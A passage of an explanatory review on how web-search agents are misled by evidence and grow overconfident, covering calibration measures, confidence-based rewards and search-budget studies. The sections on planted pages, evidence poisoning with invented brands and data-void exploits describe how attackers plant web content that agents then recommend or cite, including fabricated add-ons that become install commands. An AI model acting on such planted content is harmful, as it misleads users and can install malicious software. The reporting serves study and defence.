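In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of error, which they define as using true evidence for the wrong question. They took questions from four benchmarks and had GPT-5.4 write a close variant of each with a different answer. One question is how many new academic staff joined the University of Hong Kong in 2024 (123), and its variant is how many joined in 2023 (108). For each question, they added ten pages that answered the variant to the pool of search results. These pages competed with the real results for the ten places the agent would see.

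Three agents each attempted 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 points across the 12 combinations of agent and benchmark, but the drop was distinguishable from statistical noise in only six of them. Agents gave the nearby answer in every combination, at rates from 5% to 36%. Their results differed considerably on XBench, a set of deep-search questions.

| Agent | Right without the added pages | Right with them | Gave the nearby answer |
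|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 69.3% | 52.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 65.0% | 52.7% | 23.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.3% | 71.0% | 7.7% |

In a set of 100 runs each for Tongyi DeepResearch and Gemini, extracts from the added pages appeared every time. Tongyi DeepResearch opened at least one of the pages in 74 runs and Gemini in only two, which may explain much of the difference between them.

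These effects are far smaller than those of an outright false page, and nearby evidence can sometimes help an agent. One question was to name the protagonist of a video game that a short-lived company adapted for a console. Without the added pages, Gemini answered "Bounty Bob". The pages gave the game's name, *Venture*, and Gemini then looked up the main character and correctly answered Winky. With the added pages, its accuracy on that benchmark rose from 43.0% to 52.3%.

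Zhang and colleagues also told GPT-5 mini to keep the original question fixed and to identify exactly what each piece of evidence supports. These instructions reduced the share of nearby answers from 20.7% to 14.3%, but accuracy rose only from 52.0% to 53.7%. The model seems to have replaced most of the nearby answers it avoided with other wrong answers.

The pages were somewhat artificial, since all ten gave the same answer and repeated the variant question in different words. They were also not always true, as people who checked 40 of the variants could confirm the answers to 34. Even so, the experiment shows a weakness in checking only for independent sources, because several accurate pages with different evidence roots can all answer the wrong question. Checking each condition in the question, as Ko and colleagues do, should catch this error.

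### A hard case by design

*DRNOISE* tests agents under conditions that favor the false answer. An agent can read the false answer in one sentence but needs several searches and some reasoning to reach the true one, and no page explicitly disputes the false claim. This design is more realistic for questions about a small-town bridge or a supplier's delivery record, where one person has written a summary and few others have looked at the files, than for most well-known facts, which many pages state correctly. The deference rates of 73–98% therefore apply to obscure questions like these and are weak evidence about the web in general.

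Agents are somewhat harder to mislead on familiar subjects. In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) replaced the search engine with a language model that wrote a new page for every query, to control how many pages were false. When *every* page was false, GPT-5 mini at medium effort still answered 60% of a set of Wikipedia-based questions correctly, presumably from memory. On harder questions that models can't answer from memory, accuracy for all 12 systems dropped almost to zero.

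Rousseau and colleagues also compared false pages with irrelevant ones. DR-Tulu, a small trained research agent, gave wrong answers in 34% of runs when the pages were irrelevant and in 59% when they were relevant but false. A false page gives the agent an answer to report, so it has less reason to keep searching or give up than when the pages are irrelevant.

In another test, the content was true but the pages appeared to come from websites known for fake news. 78–80% of Search-R1's answers were correct, however many pages appeared to come from such sites. Ignoring the apparent source did no harm here because the pages were accurate. GPT-5 mini at high effort became more cautious, and the share of runs in which it used up its 100 tool calls without answering rose from 32% to 63%.

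### Planted pages among real search results

The tests above used closed or invented collections. Chen and colleagues instead planted pages among real Google results for 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. Each planted page promoted a product or service, and the researchers counted how often the agent recommended it. They tested 13 models under several kinds of manipulation.

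Overall, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the planted product, GPT-5.4 mini did so in 0.8% of cases, and Gemini 3 Flash in 31.4%. A single page imitating an authoritative source succeeded 14.2% of the time on average. Three agreeing pages of different types succeeded 24.8% of the time, and three that also cited one another succeeded 37.2% of the time. Success rose with the number of distinct sources that agreed, but repeating the same source had no effect. Similarly, Metales and colleagues found that copies sway some models mainly when they carry different names. But Zhu and colleagues found that documents beyond the first made little difference, so the effect of adding documents may depend on the task or on how different the documents look.

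The 14% average for one page is far below GPT-5.4's 80% conditional deference. The models and questions differ, but the type of claim probably matters too. A recommendation for an unknown brand looks suspicious, and real results offer well-known alternatives. An agent has no such reason to doubt a trade review about which supplier delivered on time.

A model with low rates on one kind of task may still judge poorly on another. In a smaller test, Chen and colleagues asked about add-on software for AI agents, where a recommendation becomes a command to install something. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 accepted fabricated add-ons in 17 of 18 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the opposite error, rejecting OpenClaw, a genuine agent framework, in eight of ten cases with no planted pages.

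The best evidence on newer models comes from Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*. They added pages about invented brands to a collection of 72,039 real pages and asked ten models 120 shopping questions. The false claim about each brand came in three forms: a bare assertion, a claim inside an ordinary guide or review, and a claim with apparent corroboration such as ratings, certifications and user feedback. The table shows how often three of the models endorsed an invented brand after seeing it, both with an ordinary prompt and with a warning about manipulated pages.

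| Model | Bare assertion | Inside a guide or review | With apparent corroboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% → 17% | 39% → 20% | 52% → 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33% → 33% | 48% → 49% | 47% → 43% |
| Kimi K3 | 38% → 11% | 32% → 24% | 36% → 19% |

The measure is strict, since it counts even "worth considering" as an endorsement. But stronger models still have the problem, and the warning helped GPT-5.6 Sol little. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more vulnerable when other sources seemed to support the page, although they were all part of the same fabrication.

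Bi and colleagues found that agents looked for independent evidence about the brand and then opened a page that was not planted in about 2% of runs under the ordinary prompt and about 17% under the warning. An agent first favoured an invented brand and then obtained independent evidence about it in only 23 runs with the warning, and it dropped the brand in 17 of those. The researchers conclude that verification rarely leads to recovery, but these counts, though too small to settle much, suggest that agents often recover after obtaining independent evidence and seldom obtain it. The two models tested with several rounds of searching also endorsed fewer invented brands than when they had to answer from a single search.

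Public products show the same weakness. Bi and colleagues report that a televised consumer investigation in March 2026 invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and published fake reviews of it, and that several chatbots then listed it among their top recommendations. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic test on the live web. They chose 56 topics with little reliable information, published one page on each, and questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro.

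The researchers' false page appeared in 31% of the conditions they tested, nearly always as a cited source. Excluding the newest and least visible websites, the figure was 42%. Asking in a sceptical tone made the page only slightly less likely to appear. These figures don't measure how often models were deceived, because a model can include a page in its answer without accepting the page's claims. But only 26.8% of the content that the models used or cited came with any warning to the user. On topics like these, there may be no other source for a confirmatory search to find.

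## Why does searching make agents more confident than they should be?

The footbridge agent gave its answer with high confidence after a second page that added almost nothing. Researchers usually measure an agent's confidence by asking the agent to rate it. The prompt in *LoHoSearch* (2026), a benchmark of long searches, asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score between 0% and 100%. *Calibration* is how closely these scores match the share of answers that are right. A well-calibrated agent is right on four out of five of the answers it rates at 80%.

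### Measuring overconfidence

Suppose an agent answers ten questions. It is 90% confident in eight of its answers, and five of those are right. It is 50% confident in the other two, and one of those is right.

*Expected calibration error* sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving more weight to bins that hold more answers:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr| = \frac{8}{10}\,|0.625 - 0.9| + \frac{2}{10}\,|0.5 - 0.5| = 0.22$$

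The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the confidence $q$ and the outcome $a$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (q_i - a_i)^2 = \frac{5(0.1)^2 + 3(0.9)^2 + 2(0.5)^2}{10} \approx 0.30$$

*Mean confidence on wrong answers* ignores the right ones. Here it is (3 × 0.9 + 0.5)/4 = 0.8.

Lower is better on all of these measures, but an agent can do well on one and poorly on another. If the agent had given 60% for every answer, its calibration error would be zero, because six of the ten are right, but its scores would not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. An agent that always says 90% and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet its mean confidence on wrong answers is 0.9. A rise in mean confidence on wrong answers therefore does not prove that calibration has worsened.

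### Search and code in one small model

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared how two tools affected Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model. The tool was search for factual questions and a code interpreter, which runs programs the model writes, for mathematics. They tested the model without the tool, with a prompt that offered it, and after reinforcement learning with it. The table gives mean confidence on wrong answers, with accuracy in brackets.

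| Questions | Tool | No tool | Tool offered in prompt | After training with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 (15.5%) | 0.901 (34.3%) | 0.948 (43.1%) |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 (18.7%) | 0.911 (22.4%) | 0.967 (27.4%) |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.968 (12.2%) | 0.915 (4.4%) | 0.868 (18.2%) |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 0.968 (15.7%) | 0.904 (5.8%) | 0.879 (19.8%) |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.971 (63.4%) | 0.913 (48.6%) | 0.890 (77.0%) |

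The confidence figures cover only questions that the model got wrong in all three set-ups, so each row compares the same questions. Between the first and last set-ups, confidence rose for search and fell for code, and these differences were statistically significant.

It is less clear whether search made calibration worse, because accuracy on Natural Questions nearly tripled. If the model without tools was about as confident overall as it was on these wrong answers, its confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 72 points. The trained search agent had a calibration error of 0.528, or about 53 points, so by that measure calibration probably improved. On HotpotQA, the same comparison suggests a slight worsening, from about 67 points to 70. The table does show that search made the model more confident in answers that were still wrong, which is a problem for anyone who uses the confidence score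 to decide what to double-check.

The code agent was poorly calibrated after ordinary training. Its calibration error on AIME 2024 was 0.692, much higher than the search agent's on Natural Questions.

### Why search might feel like diligence

Xuan and colleagues attribute the contrast to the feedback each tool gives. Code can fail visibly, with a syntax error or a crash, although a program that runs can still compute the wrong thing. A search nearly always returns results, whether or not they answer the question, and those results tend to share words with the query. The researchers suggest that the model mistakes this overlap for support and treats searching as "due diligence".

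This explanation is plausible, but the experiment measured confidence, not its cause. It never compared the two tools on the same questions. Confidence on the mathematics problems also started at 0.97, so it had little room to rise. Accuracy fell on all three sets of mathematics problems when the prompt merely offered the interpreter, so part of the drop in confidence may reflect a small model's difficulty with an unfamiliar tool. A better test would give one model both tools on the same questions and vary whether the model is told when a search fails.

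When Zhang, Wan and colleagues gave agents a silently broken search tool, the models nearly always recognised the results as useless. So models don't treat every search result as support, though a page that is on topic but wrong is much harder to spot than an irrelevant one.

Tests with a better search tool fit the explanation more closely. In Xuan and colleagues' main experiments, agents searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, the trained 3B agent was right 34.8% of the time with this copy and 76.2% with live web search. Its calibration error fell from 0.610 to 0.213. If the agent was overconfident throughout, adding this error to its accuracy gives an average confidence of about 96% with the Wikipedia copy and 97% with live search. It seems to have been almost as confident when search usually failed as when it usually worked.

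Writing code doesn't prevent overconfidence when the model cannot see the results of running it. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents estimated the chance that a coding agent had solved each of 100 software tasks. They could read the code but not the test results. For failed attempts, 62% of the estimates still gave a 70% or higher chance of success. This fits the idea that seeing failures, rather than working with code, keeps confidence down.

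### Rewards that count only the answer

The rise from 0.901 to 0.948 on Natural Questions came after training, so the reward may also be a cause. Search-R1, the method Xuan and colleagues used to train the search agent, gives a right answer the same reward whether the agent reached it carefully or carelessly, and whether it stated 55% or 100% confidence. Saying "I don't know" gets no more reward than a wrong guess, so the model gets the most reward by always guessing.

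In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured how training with an answer-only reward affects confidence when a model does no searching. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions and supplied eight paragraphs with each, sometimes leaving out those needed to answer it. The trained model was right 63.0% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.37. Because those figures add up to 100%, the model must have claimed almost complete certainty for every answer, including those it could only have guessed. On six other datasets, training raised its average calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46.

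So an answer-only reward can produce overconfidence by itself. But it can't fully explain Xuan and colleagues' contrast, because their code agent also learned from a reward for right answers, and its confidence on wrong ones fell. Perhaps visible errors counteract the reward's effect, but nobody has tested that combination directly.

Rewarding agents only for correct answers also leaves faults in how they search. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that about 23% of runs by a 3B agent trained this way skipped searching, repeated a query word for word, or issued a malformed one. Those runs gave the right answer 19.8% of the time, compared with 52.0% for the rest. Hard questions may cause both the faults and the wrong answers, so this comparison may overstate the harm. But when Wang and colleagues rewarded the agent first for retrieving text that contained the answer,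 and only afterwards for answering, the share of faulty runs fell to about 7% and accuracy rose.

### Seeking confirmation

An agent can also become too confident by choosing checks that are likely to confirm its answer. *Failing to Falsify* measured this in eleven language models with a version of Wason's number game. On each turn, the model states its guess at the hidden rule and then proposes three numbers to test. The researchers divided the number of proposals that broke the model's guess by the number that fitted it. In Wason's original study, this ratio was 1.79 for people whose first announced rule was correct and 0.24 for those whose first was wrong.

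Most of the models behaved like the second group. Qwen3-32B with reasoning on had a ratio of 0.14, so in only about one test in eight would a "yes" have shown that its guess was too narrow. It found the rule in 41% of games. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a ratio of 0.66 and found the rule in 73%.

Models that tested against their guesses more often also tended to succeed more often. Stronger models might simply do both, so changing the behaviour within a model gives better evidence. Telling Qwen3-32B to construct a triple that was opposite to the previous one in some respect raised its ratio to 0.54 and its success rate to 61%. Confirmation-seeking is not the only factor, however. Switching on reasoning lowered the ratio for all three Qwen3 models, from 0.50 to 0.14 for the largest, yet all three solved more games.

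If the true rule is narrower than the guess, a triple that fits the guess can still get a "no" and show that the guess is wrong. But the game mostly uses broad rules, so confirming tests seldom expose a wrong guess. Similarly, a search query that includes the proposed answer seldom exposes a wrong one when the web has many pages on the subject.

A wrong guess can harm a search at several stages. When Xiao and Yu had the user suggest a wrong answer, GPT-5.6 Sol lost 42 points of accuracy, mainly because its queries no longer brought up the contrary evidence. Qwen3-Next still found most of that evidence but opened it 32.5 points less often. MiniMax M2.5 usually opened it, but in 45% of those runs its answer was still scored as following the user's wrong guess. This scoring can be mistaken when an answer merely mentions the wrong name. Because the suggestion came from a user, some of the harm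 may also reflect deference to a person rather than a preference for agreeable evidence. When the models stated their own guess before searching, the effects were smaller and less consistent.

*Lost in the Maze* (2025) uses a language model to find this bias in ordinary search traces. The model flags a run if the agent spent more than half its tool calls on the same wrong answer. This would catch an agent stuck on one answer, but also one that was trying to disprove it.

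None of these experiments shows how much confirming searches raise stated confidence. It is reasonable to infer that they do raise it, because an agent that sees only agreement has no reason to lower its score. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests a related explanation for overconfidence in agents generally, which is that once an agent has committed to an action, it tends to justify the action rather than criticise it. Asking for criticism instead seems to help. In the software experiment above, telling the reviewing agent to look for faults cut the share of failed attempts it rated at 70% or more from 72% to 45%. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) likewise found that reasoning improved calibration largely because models explored alternatives and backtracked.

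### Rewarding honest confidence

The remedy that Xuan and colleagues propose is to have the agent state its confidence during training and make the reward depend on it. They start from the reward that Damani and colleagues introduced, which subtracts a Brier penalty with a weight $\lambda$:

$$R = a - \lambda (q - a)^2$$

As before, $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence. Damani and colleagues set $\lambda = 1$, so a right answer scores $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one scores $-q^2$. An answer given with full confidence ($q = 1$) scores 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, which discourages bluffing.

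If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, its expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$$

which is highest at $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. The agent does best by stating its true chance of being right, and among honest answers, the likelier one earns more. Damani and colleagues prove this and show that it holds for a wider class of penalties.

When an agent reports zero confidence, a right answer earns $1 - 1 = 0$ and a wrong one also earns 0, so an agent that always does this has no reason to search well. Even an honest agent gains little from improving on hard questions. Raising its chance of being right, $p$, from 0.1 to 0.2 increases its expected reward by only 0.03, compared with 0.1 under the answer-only reward. An agent early in training could therefore learn to report zero confidence before it learns to find better answers.

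Xuan and colleagues' *margin-separated* reward closes this loophole:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\bigl[1-(1-q)^2\bigr] & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -\beta_2\, q^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

If the agent states zero confidence, a right answer now scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Whatever confidence it states, a right answer scores at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0.

This reward is closer to the earlier formula than it looks. When $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ both equal $\beta$, dividing the whole reward by $1+\beta$ gives the earlier formula with $\lambda = \beta/(1+\beta)$. For example, $\beta = 1$ corresponds to a Brier penalty weight of one half. Any weight below 1 leaves a margin. If $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ differ, an agent no longer earns the most by reporting its confidence honestly. With $\beta_2$ twice $\beta_1$, an agent that is right half the time earns the most by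 claiming 33% confidence.

The results for the 3B search agent show how much the weight matters.

| Reward | Right, Natural Questions | Calibration error | Right, SimpleQA Verified | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 43.1% | 0.528 | 34.8% | 0.610 |
| Brier penalty, weight 1 | 22.3% | 0.091 | 21.2% | 0.027 |
| Brier penalty, weight 1/3 | 44.5% | 0.307 | 35.8% | 0.203 |
| Margin-separated | 45.5% | 0.303 | 36.6% | 0.192 |

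At weight 1, the agent is almost perfectly calibrated but gets far fewer questions right, as the loophole would predict. Damani and colleagues used the same weight and saw no such drop in accuracy. Their model scored 62.1%, against 63.0% with the answer-only reward, while its calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.03. Their questions came with paragraphs, and the model got most of them right, so it had more to gain from being right than a small agent that usually fails.

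The margin-separated reward cut calibration error by 23% to 68% across three models and three sets of questions. The largest fall was on SimpleQA Verified, which the agents had not trained on. Accuracy stayed about the same or rose in nearly every case, and confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. The gap between this reward and the Brier penalty at weight 1/3 is small, and for the 3B agent it could easily be noise.

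Even so, the agent remains overconfident, with an error of about 0.30 on Natural Questions. The method also adjusts only the agent's stated confidence and doesn't improve the evidence behind its answer. A footbridge agent trained this way might say 60% instead of 95% because dates it found on two web pages were often wrong during training, but it still wouldn't detect that one page had copied the other. Zhao and colleagues' reward for independent roots addresses that problem.

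### When search helps

Searching does not always make calibration worse. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) reports a large improvement with search, but on an unusual task. The researchers took 300 sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where scientists label their findings as low, medium, high or very high confidence. They removed the labels and asked models to guess them. Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed 48.7% correctly without search and 89.3% with it.

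This tests whether a model can recover the experts' confidence. The reports are public and print each label beside its sentence, so a search could find the missing word. The result is good evidence that search helps a model report other people's uncertainty, but weak evidence about how search affects the footbridge agent's trust in its own answer.

Lacombe and colleagues also found that as Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned for longer without search, up to 384 tokens, its overestimate of the experts' confidence grew from 6% to 21%. Longer reasoning evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will consider alternatives.

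Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, tested search on forecasts, where a stated probability is the answer itself. Ten models estimated the chance of "yes" in 150 prediction markets, at five points in each market's life, with and without web search. The search tool returned only pages from before the date of the forecast. Lee and colleagues scored the models against the market price:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{model's Brier score}}{\text{market's Brier score}}$$

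A positive score means the model beat the market. Search improved every model's overall score by between 0.14 and 0.59, but the effect depended heavily on the subject.

| Subject | Models that search helped | Average change in skill |
|---|---|---|
| Macroeconomics | 10 of 10 | +0.96 |
| Sports | 10 of 10 | +0.39 |
| Financial markets | 5 of 10 | +0.07 |
| Science and technology | 4 of 10 | −0.03 |
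| Politics | 3 of 10 | −0.08 |

The worst case was GPT-5.2 on politics. Its score fell from −0.005 without search, almost matching the market, to −0.484 with search, which means its Brier score was 48% worse than the market's. Lee and colleagues suggest that public web pages contain more of the relevant information for some subjects than for others. Each subject has only 30 markets and no confidence intervals, so the small averages in the last three rows may not differ from zero.

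The Brier score also combines calibration with how informative the forecasts are, so a model can become more overconfident and still score better because it has learned the latest inflation figure. *TimeSeek* therefore shows that search usually makes forecasts more useful, which is compatible with Xuan and colleagues' finding that search makes a model more confident when it is wrong.

A smaller experiment in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) found less benefit from web search. Four models estimated numerical quantities with and without it, and search gave the better estimate in only 39.8% of comparisons. It more than doubled Claude Sonnet's median error. Search did the most harm on personality and health data, where the models may already have had good estimates that the search results displaced.

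### How overconfident are newer agents?

The worry that searching makes agents overconfident goes back to 2025, when BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart reported higher calibration errors for agents with browsing than for models without tools. Those models are now old, and Xuan and colleagues tested no models larger than 7B parameters.

*Last Step Matters* (2026) gives more recent figures for agents on BrowseComp-type questions. Halfway through a run, mean confidence was 77%, although only 31% of runs would succeed. By the end, mean confidence had fallen to 65%, and the calibration error had dropped from 0.46 to 0.34. So further searching can lower confidence, presumably because the agent fails to find what it needs on a hard question. At both points, the calibration error almost exactly equals mean confidence minus the success rate. That can happen only if the agent was overconfident,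 or at best accurate, at every level of confidence it stated, low or high.

Overconfidence varies widely among the strongest models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited question-answering agents from six laboratories. GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90–100%, averaging about 98%, and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 spread its scores more widely, and was close to calibrated in the clean condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. So a capable model can use tools without becoming severely overconfident, but a user who sees "98%" has to know which model it came from to judge how much to trust it.

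Agents' confidence scores may also be unsafe to use for deciding when to stop searching. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, studied traces of up to 50 steps from four models. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the number of steps taken. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the late steps, when an agent is most likely to be deciding whether to stop.

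## Does more searching solve the problem?

If an agent's stated confidence is a poor guide to when it should stop, a developer could ignore it and make the agent search more. "More searching" can mean more queries, more new evidence or more independent evidence roots, and an agent can easily make more queries without finding new evidence or another independent root. The footbridge agent made two queries and found two pages, but both pages had the same root.

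FutureSearch's *Deep Research* (2025) describes a more extreme case. FutureSearch asked Perplexity's deep-research tool for the website Our World in Data's figure for the UK's total excess deaths per million people by the end of 2023. The tool searched six times with variants of "UK excess deaths per million 2023" and kept finding the same four or five sources, a pattern Ko and colleagues would call stagnation. Any of those sources could have led it to an interactive chart or the underlying dataset, but it used neither and got the answer wrong.

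Continuing to search helped on another question, which asked for the original source of a claim about a shortage of cybersecurity workers. OpenAI's tool failed to read an interactive map, stopped, and named the claim as its own source. Perplexity's tool continued and correctly traced the figure to the company Lightcast. Both tools are old now, but the two cases show why the number of searches is a poor measure of how well a claim was checked.

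### When the first search finds everything

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that one search is often enough. The researchers had Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model with nine billion parameters, label 293 claims as supported, refuted, lacking enough evidence or having conflicting evidence. About two thirds of the claims came from FEVER and FEVER 2.0, which are based on Wikipedia, and the rest from AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims with evidence from the web.

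The researchers compared five ways of controlling the search:

- A *single pass* searches once, with the claim itself as the query.
- A *gate* asks the model whether the evidence is sufficient and, if it isn't, searches for the missing fact.
- A *question ledger* has the model write up to three questions about the claim, searches for each, and follows up on those still open.
- A *dependency controller* puts the answer to one question into the next query.
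- A *tool agent* chooses its own searches and decides which passages to read.

Whichever method gathered the evidence, the same model then read at most eight passages and gave a verdict.

In the first test, the collections held only passages that the benchmarks' annotators had marked as evidence. They held about 50 passages for each Wikipedia set and between one and ten for each AVeriTeC claim. The single pass delivered a complete set of this evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The table combines the three sets of claims and includes a second test, which used full collections.

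| Search method | Model calls per claim, small collections | Right | Model calls per claim, full collections | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 1.1 | 73.4% | 1.0 | 51.5% |
| Gate | 2.4 | 71.7% | 2.4 | 51.5% |
| Question ledger | 4.5 | 71.7% | 4.6 | 52.2% |
| Tool agent | 6.0 | 70.6% | 9.3 | 53.2% |
| Dependency controller | 8.7 | 54.6% | Not tested | Not tested |

With the small collections, the other methods used two to nine times as many model calls and did no better. For 273 of the 293 claims, the gate gave the model the same input as the single pass. Small differences in the table mean little, because 20 verdicts changed when the researchers reran the single pass with the same inputs.

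Most of the errors came after the search. The system answered "not enough information" on 34 claims that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted, and in 33 of these cases the model had the complete evidence. One of these claims was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found a sentence describing the holiday as honouring those contributions. The model correctly reasoned that this refuted the claim and marked the sentence as refuting evidence, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage was marked as supporting the claim, an automatic rule changed the verdict to "not enough information". A second search could only have found the same sentence, which the model had already interpreted correctly.

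Automatic rules like this one overturned the model's verdict in 18 of the 33 cases. Another rule, meant for claims about what somebody said, sent "35% of revenue goes to states" for extra review because it misclassified "states" as a verb. In the other 15 cases, the model left the claim undecided. For example, when a film was described as science fiction, the model did not treat that as proof that the film wasn't horror, which is arguably fair.

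Larger models had similar trouble. The researchers gave ten models, with up to 122 billion parameters, identical sets of passages. The models abstained on 8% to 38% of the claims that annotators had marked as supported or refuted, and the nine-billion-parameter model had the lowest rate. However, the researchers did not check whether the passages in this test were complete.

When evidence is easy to find, better reading or better rules would fix more errors than extra searches, because the search step already works. But Pavlíček and colleagues deliberately made the evidence easy to find. Each search could return up to 40 candidates from a collection of about 50 passages, so a second search could add almost nothing.

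### When the evidence is hard to find

The full collections contained 20.8 million Wikipedia passages and, for the AVeriTeC claims, 72,768 archived web documents. The single pass lost 19 points on FEVER, 17 on FEVER 2.0 and 29 on AVeriTeC, and no other method recovered the loss.

This time, a second search had evidence left to find on the Wikipedia claims, because the single pass failed to deliver complete evidence for 19 claims whose evidence was in the collection. The question ledger completed the evidence for five claims but lost it for two others. The tool agent made about nine model calls per claim but ended with complete evidence for only 85 of 128 claims, compared with 109 for the single pass. For AVeriTeC, many of the pages the annotators cited were missing from the collection, so no search could have recovered them.

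Missing evidence does not explain the fall in accuracy on the Wikipedia claims, however. Where the annotators had found evidence, the single pass was right on 101 of 128 claims with both the small collections and all of Wikipedia. On the 65 claims they had labelled as lacking enough evidence, it was right on 49 with the small collections and 14 with all of Wikipedia. The small collections often contained nothing about the subject of these claims, and the model abstained. With all of Wikipedia, it found related pages and gave a definite verdict on 48 of the 65. The researchers did not check these verdicts, so some may be justified. If most are not, finding more text on a subject led the model to accept answers prematurely.

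Further runs did not change the results much. When the researchers repeated the full-collection test under steadier computing conditions, the gate scored one to four points above the single pass. On 714 new Wikipedia claims, the tool agent scored 1.5 points below it, with an uncertainty range from 5.2 points below to 2.1 above.

These results are good evidence that a small model seldom finds what it missed by searching again, but much weaker evidence about independent checks. One small model wrote all the follow-up queries, and a stronger one might write better ones. The queries also looked for missing facts, never for a source that relied on different original evidence. And in these benchmarks, the annotated evidence determines the correct verdict on a claim. If a Wikipedia sentence were wrong, a system that found independent evidence against it would lose points for saying so.

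A smaller test had mixed results. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) describes a system that searches a second time only when the model is not confident. It did so for about a quarter of 63 AVeriTeC claims and a third of 55 claims about climate. Compared with searching once, this got six more AVeriTeC claims right but two fewer climate claims. The second search also returned more passages than the single search, so the gain may not come from the extra query.

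### Search limits and plateaus

In *FIRE*, Xie, Xing and colleagues (2024) tried requiring extra searches. Their fact-checking system, also called FIRE, has a model either give a verdict or write another query, depending on its confidence. With no minimum number of searches, GPT-4o-mini's searches cost $0.44 for 631 claims. Requiring at least one search per claim raised the cost to $0.83, and requiring at least two raised it to $0.87. Neither rule improved overall performance. The researchers concluded that most of the claims were simple enough to need little searching, and that extra results can add noise.

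This is reasonable evidence against forcing a first search on a model that already knows the answer. It is weaker evidence about a second search, because the system cannot have searched twice for every claim, as the rule requires. At the stated price of about $0.00105 per search, the $0.87 bill covers roughly 830 searches, or 1.3 per claim.

McCleary and Ghawaly (2026), in *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions*, instead varied the maximum number of searches. They tested six models on three sets of questions and concluded that accuracy levels off after about three searches. Their results, when averaged over the six models, are less uniform than that conclusion suggests.

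| Questions | One search | Three searches | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59.2% | 72.1% | 76.6% |
| HotpotQA | 56.1% | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 17.4% | 28.5% | 34.4% |

Only HotpotQA has a clear plateau. On the other two datasets, removing the search limit added another four to six points on average. Some models gained much more, such as DeepSeek V3 (15 points on TriviaQA) and GPT-4.1 mini (12 points on 2WikiMultihopQA). Most of the early gains also have little to do with checking. HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA questions require several linked facts, so an agent often uses its second search to find the next fact rather than to check an answer it already has.

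Accuracy can also plateau because the agent stops using its allowance. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) raised the limit for a Gemini 2.5 Pro agent from 30 searches to 100 on BrowseComp questions, but the average number of searches rose only from 13.8 to 14.2. The agent usually stopped because it thought it had an answer or was stuck. Similarly, in the mathematical model in *DRNOISE*, a larger limit makes no difference to an agent that quits early. When the researchers displayed the remaining budget after every step, accuracy on BrowseComp kept rising as the limit grew.

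The same thing happened with an agent that looks up facts in a database of linked records. *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) reports that the agent's accuracy rose with the limit on tool calls up to about 30, then levelled off. At that limit, the agent finished nearly every question, taking 11 to 13 turns on average. Rousseau and colleagues found that several of their systems levelled off after a few calls, whereas GPT-5 mini at high effort improved more gradually. No general number of searches marks the point after which more searching is useless.

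### Over-searching and under-searching

Extra searches can do harm when a question has no answer. For *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) collected 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?" Across nine models, access to search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. But the share of unanswerable questions the models declined to answer fell from 54.7% to 47.7%.

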